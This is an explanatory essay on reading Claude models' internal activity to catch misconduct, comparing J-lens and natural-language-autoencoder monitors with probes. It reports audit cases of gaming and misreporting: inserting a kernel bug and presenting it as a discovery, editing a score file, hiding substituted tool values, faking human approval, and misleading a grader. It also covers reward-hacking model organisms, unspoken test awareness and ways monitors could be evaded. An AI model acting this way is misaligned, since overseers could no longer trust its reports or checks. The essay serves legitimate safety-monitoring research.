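A monitor could measure how active the shared machinery is without reading what it contains. High activity might indicate that a model is working hard, but honest and dishonest work can be equally difficult. Low activity isn't reassuring either, because the model might be acting out of habit or failing at the task, as people with weaker MD responses sometimes were.

Activity could still help a monitor decide where to look. Suppose a model answers a complicated request in one line while its shared machinery is active at many tokens. Much of the reasoning probably went unwritten, and a slower tool could read the content at those tokens. The activity would justify investigating but wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing, since a model solving a math problem without writing out the steps would show the same pattern.

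### Signs of misconduct in the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues read the content directly in six cases from audits of Claude models.

| Situation | What Claude did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 read emails about the affair and its own shutdown | Declined to blackmail the executive | "leverage", "threat", "survival", "fake" |
| Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic | Ignored them and reported invented research progress | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
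| Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel | Decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score | Edited the score file instead | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Opus 4.6 received a wrong value from a tool | Substituted the right value without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Opus 4.6 needed approval for an action | Had another agent approve it and presented this as a human's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

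In the kernel case, "fake" appeared before Claude had written any word related to deception, so a monitor of the shared machinery could have raised an alarm earlier than one that read only the text. Similar words also appeared in quite different tasks, so Claude seems to have a small vocabulary for judging that something is wrong. A monitor could watch for these words in many domains.

However, the words don't show who is doing what. "Fraud" appeared when Claude passed off an agent's approval as a human's, but also when someone else tried to deceive Claude with fabricated search results. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong value, and the researchers link it to instructions that described tool calls as private. In the blackmail scenario, the readout included "assassination" and "murder" just before Claude's response, yet the unaltered model attempted blackmail in none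 of the 180 runs. A monitor that treated every such word as a sign of a plan would raise many false alarms.

We also can't tell from these cases how often the same words appear in ordinary use, because the cases come from audits designed to look for problems. The researchers made a more systematic comparison with two models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave.

The first model learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers fine-tuned it on documents about reward hacking, trained it on coding problems, and then gave it safety training, which only partly removed the misbehavior. Gurnee and colleagues tested it after each stage on 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the ten highest-ranked words. At the start of a response, these words were common after all three stages and almost absent in a comparison model.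 They appeared even for a routine request to write a credit-card number checker.

The signal grew stronger as the model practiced cheating, then weakened with safety training. This is mild evidence that practice doesn't hide misconduct from the lens, though much longer training might have a different effect.

The second model learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which is a program that scores answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher, and it hid this reason from users. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens, an older method, found neither in the trained model.

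Both results would be useful for checking a model before release. They are less useful for monitoring individual conversations, because the signal was present whether or not the current response was harmful. A monitor based on it would flag every coding answer, not just those that contain sabotage.

The samples are also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the comparison model had triggered no alarms on 40 requests, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent.

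### Turning activity into sentences

A tool that writes sentences might show who is deceiving whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy receives a single vector h of the model's internal activity and describes it in a few short passages. The second copy receives only this description and tries to reconstruct h. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method uses a second copy because nobody knows what an activity vector means, so nobody can check the description directly.

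The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which kept the descriptions readable. They then trained the pair to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity vector and E is an average over many examples. If the squared error averages 3 for the reconstruction and 10 for guessing h̄, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

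This training requires no examples of dangerous behavior, which is its main advantage for finding unforeseen problems. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool helped reveal an attempt to mislead a grader. Claude had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its internal activity did, and they presented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

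The researchers also edited some descriptions and used the second copy to turn the edits into changes in the model's activity. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than a random change. This suggests that the description captured something that affected the choice.

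### Unspoken tests and hidden motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They used it to describe the model's activity at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a grading program marked the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. The program marked more than 5 percent of transcripts as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in writing.

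Nobody can observe what Claude "believes" about a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. These checks are reasonable, but they don't establish how accurate the tool is. In the blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than Claude had stated openly, partly because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant sentence.

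In another experiment, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Developers had trained it to exploit a reward model's biases, as in the J-lens study. Agents with the autoencoder could find the motive without seeing the training data, and the autoencoder's own training text did not mention it. According to the website Noqta, these agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines.

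The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the model often mentioned reward models, while the output of one about two-thirds of the way through included individual biases but not the motive behind them. A monitor at the wrong layer could miss that motive, which is the most important fact.

Some descriptions are false. The tool might correctly identify a text as being about Korean history but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. But a monitor often needs the details, such as whether Claude is detecting a fraud or committing one.

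The amount of text generation required is another obstacle. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token would take roughly 500 times as much text generation as the original response. The researchers say describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Someone still has to define harm

Even a perfect readout would not complete the fourth step of the argument, because a person or program would still have to decide which content should raise an alarm. The J-lens study used a list of words related to deception. The autoencoder study needed a grading program built specifically to recognize test awareness, which was difficult to design because a description of an exam-style question can look like awareness of being tested. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the program on 97 percent of them, but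 that check doesn't measure how well a grader would recognize a danger it had no instructions about.

A J-lens monitor is also similar to a probe. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens score for a word such as "fraud" is a weighted sum of the model's activations, like a probe's score, but the weights don't come from labeled examples. The lens provides something close to a ready-made probe for every word in the vocabulary, though someone still has to choose which words to monitor.

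A language model could instead read the whole list and judge whether anything looked harmful. It would have general knowledge about fraud, poison and sabotage, so it might recognize a case that no one had put in a training set. This is the best argument for a shared monitor, and it doesn't require the readout to contain a special danger signal.

Claude's own judgments could make the task easier. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a user mentioned taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. While Claude was still reading the message, "safe" appeared in the J-lens for the smaller dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. A monitor could look for judgments like these in medicine, coding and finance. But it would miss harm that the model did not recognize, such as deleting evidence it had classified as clutter.

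### How many alarms would be false?

A single monitor could reduce the false alarms that build up when a company runs many probes. Suppose the company has 20, each of which flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the proportion of harmless conversations flagged by at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.182

or 18.2 percent. The total would be lower if several probes tended to make the same mistakes.

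The company could bring the total back to 1 percent by making each probe strict enough to flag only about 0.05 percent of harmless conversations, but each probe would then miss more real cases. If the scores for harmless and harmful conversations followed bell curves of the same width, a probe that had caught 90 percent of its targets would catch about 62 percent. A shared monitor would avoid these extra misses only if it detected each danger about as well as the probe built for it.

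The monitor would still face the problem that harm is rare. If harm occurs in a fraction π of conversations, and the monitor catches a fraction d of harmful ones and flags a fraction f of harmless ones, the proportion of alerts that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to one million conversations, 100 of them harmful. It assumes that the shared monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, and that the 20 probes together do the same. The second check catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations it receives.

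| System | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent probes with 1% false alarms each | 90 | About 182,000 | 0.05% |
| One monitor with 1% false alarms | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The same monitor, then a check that wrongly confirms 1% of its false alarms | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
| The same monitor, then a check that wrongly confirms 20% of its false alarms | 81 | About 2,000 | 4% |

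Reading shared machinery does not by itself change this arithmetic. The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000 harmless conversations, for half of its alerts to be correct without a second check.

The last two rows show why the second check should use different evidence. A program that reads the same list of words is likely to repeat the first monitor's mistakes. Checking whether Claude changed a file or sent a message would be more independent.

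Sampling many tokens creates a similar problem within a single conversation. If a grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 and its errors were independent, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would produce a false alarm in about 5 percent of harmless transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4 percent) as test-aware and found that both were about designing evaluations.

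### What one monitor could miss

A monitor on the J-space would miss reasoning that never enters the J-space, and the original lens can only partly read concepts that don't have a single token. Better tools may fill some of these gaps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that fits separate matrices to different clusters of activity and gives less weight to the noisy ones. It reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens, which suggests that the original caused at least some of the gaps.

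The autoencoder expresses everything in words, which lets it describe a phrase or a relationship but may also give it blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor (a hidden instruction to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger) might be unable to put the trigger into words. A probe or another direct analysis of the activity might still detect it.

A failure in a single shared monitor could also undermine detection of every danger at once. If a new version of a model stored intermediate results differently, a monitor that depended on the old format could stop working for all of them, whereas separate probes might fail to different degrees.

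Training could cause this kind of failure. Dubach worries in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader. Developers might do this by accident, because training on a model's words can also change its silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during uninterrupted work, and Claude behaved better. Removing those words undid most of the improvement.

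In that experiment, the readout and the behavior improved together. Other training might improve the readout without changing the behavior, and the monitor would then give false reassurance.

For now, Claude doesn't seem able to hide its thoughts when told to. When researchers told it not to think about one of 40 concepts while copying a sentence, the concept still appeared among the top five words at some point in nearly every trial. Words related to failure appeared in 93 percent of trials. But an instruction is much weaker than training, so this is limited evidence about a model that developers have repeatedly rewarded for evading a monitor.

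### Using probes and shared readouts together

Probes take little compute and work well when a company can collect good examples of the danger. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that the probes in use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are designed to detect misuse by people, not misconduct by the model. Goodfire's work on reward hacking suggests that probes can also detect some misconduct by models, but a company cannot collect examples of a kind of misconduct it has not foreseen.

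A shared readout could help find those examples. An early version of Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. If a similar investigation uncovered a new kind of deception, the company could collect more cases and train a probe to detect it. The probe could then check every conversation, and the slower autoencoder would be needed only to find new problems.

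Anthropic already uses some of this work. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activity into text are forming the basis of production monitors, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Neel Nanda is more pessimistic. According to a summary on a course page by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several defenses. Both positions support using internal monitors alongside checks on what a model writes and does.

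### A direct comparison on unseen dangers

Neither main study shows whether a shared monitor works better than probes on new dangers. In the audit of the model that pleases reward models, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that probes might also detect unspoken test awareness, but they did not test this.

A fair comparison would start with several kinds of misconduct, such as sabotaging code, falsifying accounts, manipulating a user and concealing a failed experiment. Researchers would leave out one kind and train a separate probe on each of the others. They would also train a single probe on all of those others together, since it might generalize better than the separate ones. They would then test every probe on the kind they had left out, and repeat the process until each kind had been left out once.

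The shared monitor would apply the J-lens or an autoencoder to the same conversations. A language model would judge the readouts, using general instructions that the researchers had fixed before seeing the excluded cases. A second language model would judge the conversations alone. If the second model did just as well, the internal readouts would add little, even if their words looked alarming.

Every system should have the same total false-alarm rate, perhaps 0.1 percent. Measuring a rate that low requires many harmless conversations, since even 50,000 would produce only about 50 false alarms. The conversations should include legitimate work on the same subjects as the misconduct, such as investigating fraud or writing a crime novel, because the shared monitor is most likely to raise false alarms on these.

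The researchers should also test how many more cases the probes and the shared monitor catch together than the probes catch alone. If the probes catch 60 of 100 unfamiliar cases and the shared monitor catches 50, the combination could catch from 60 to 100, depending on how many both catch. A shared monitor with a lower overall score could still be valuable if it caught cases the probes missed.

Finally, the comparison should include a model that has practiced the same misconduct many times. The researchers could track the readout as the behavior became routine, then suppress the shared format and see whether the misconduct continued. If it did, the monitor would be detecting a signal that accompanied the behavior but was no longer necessary for it.
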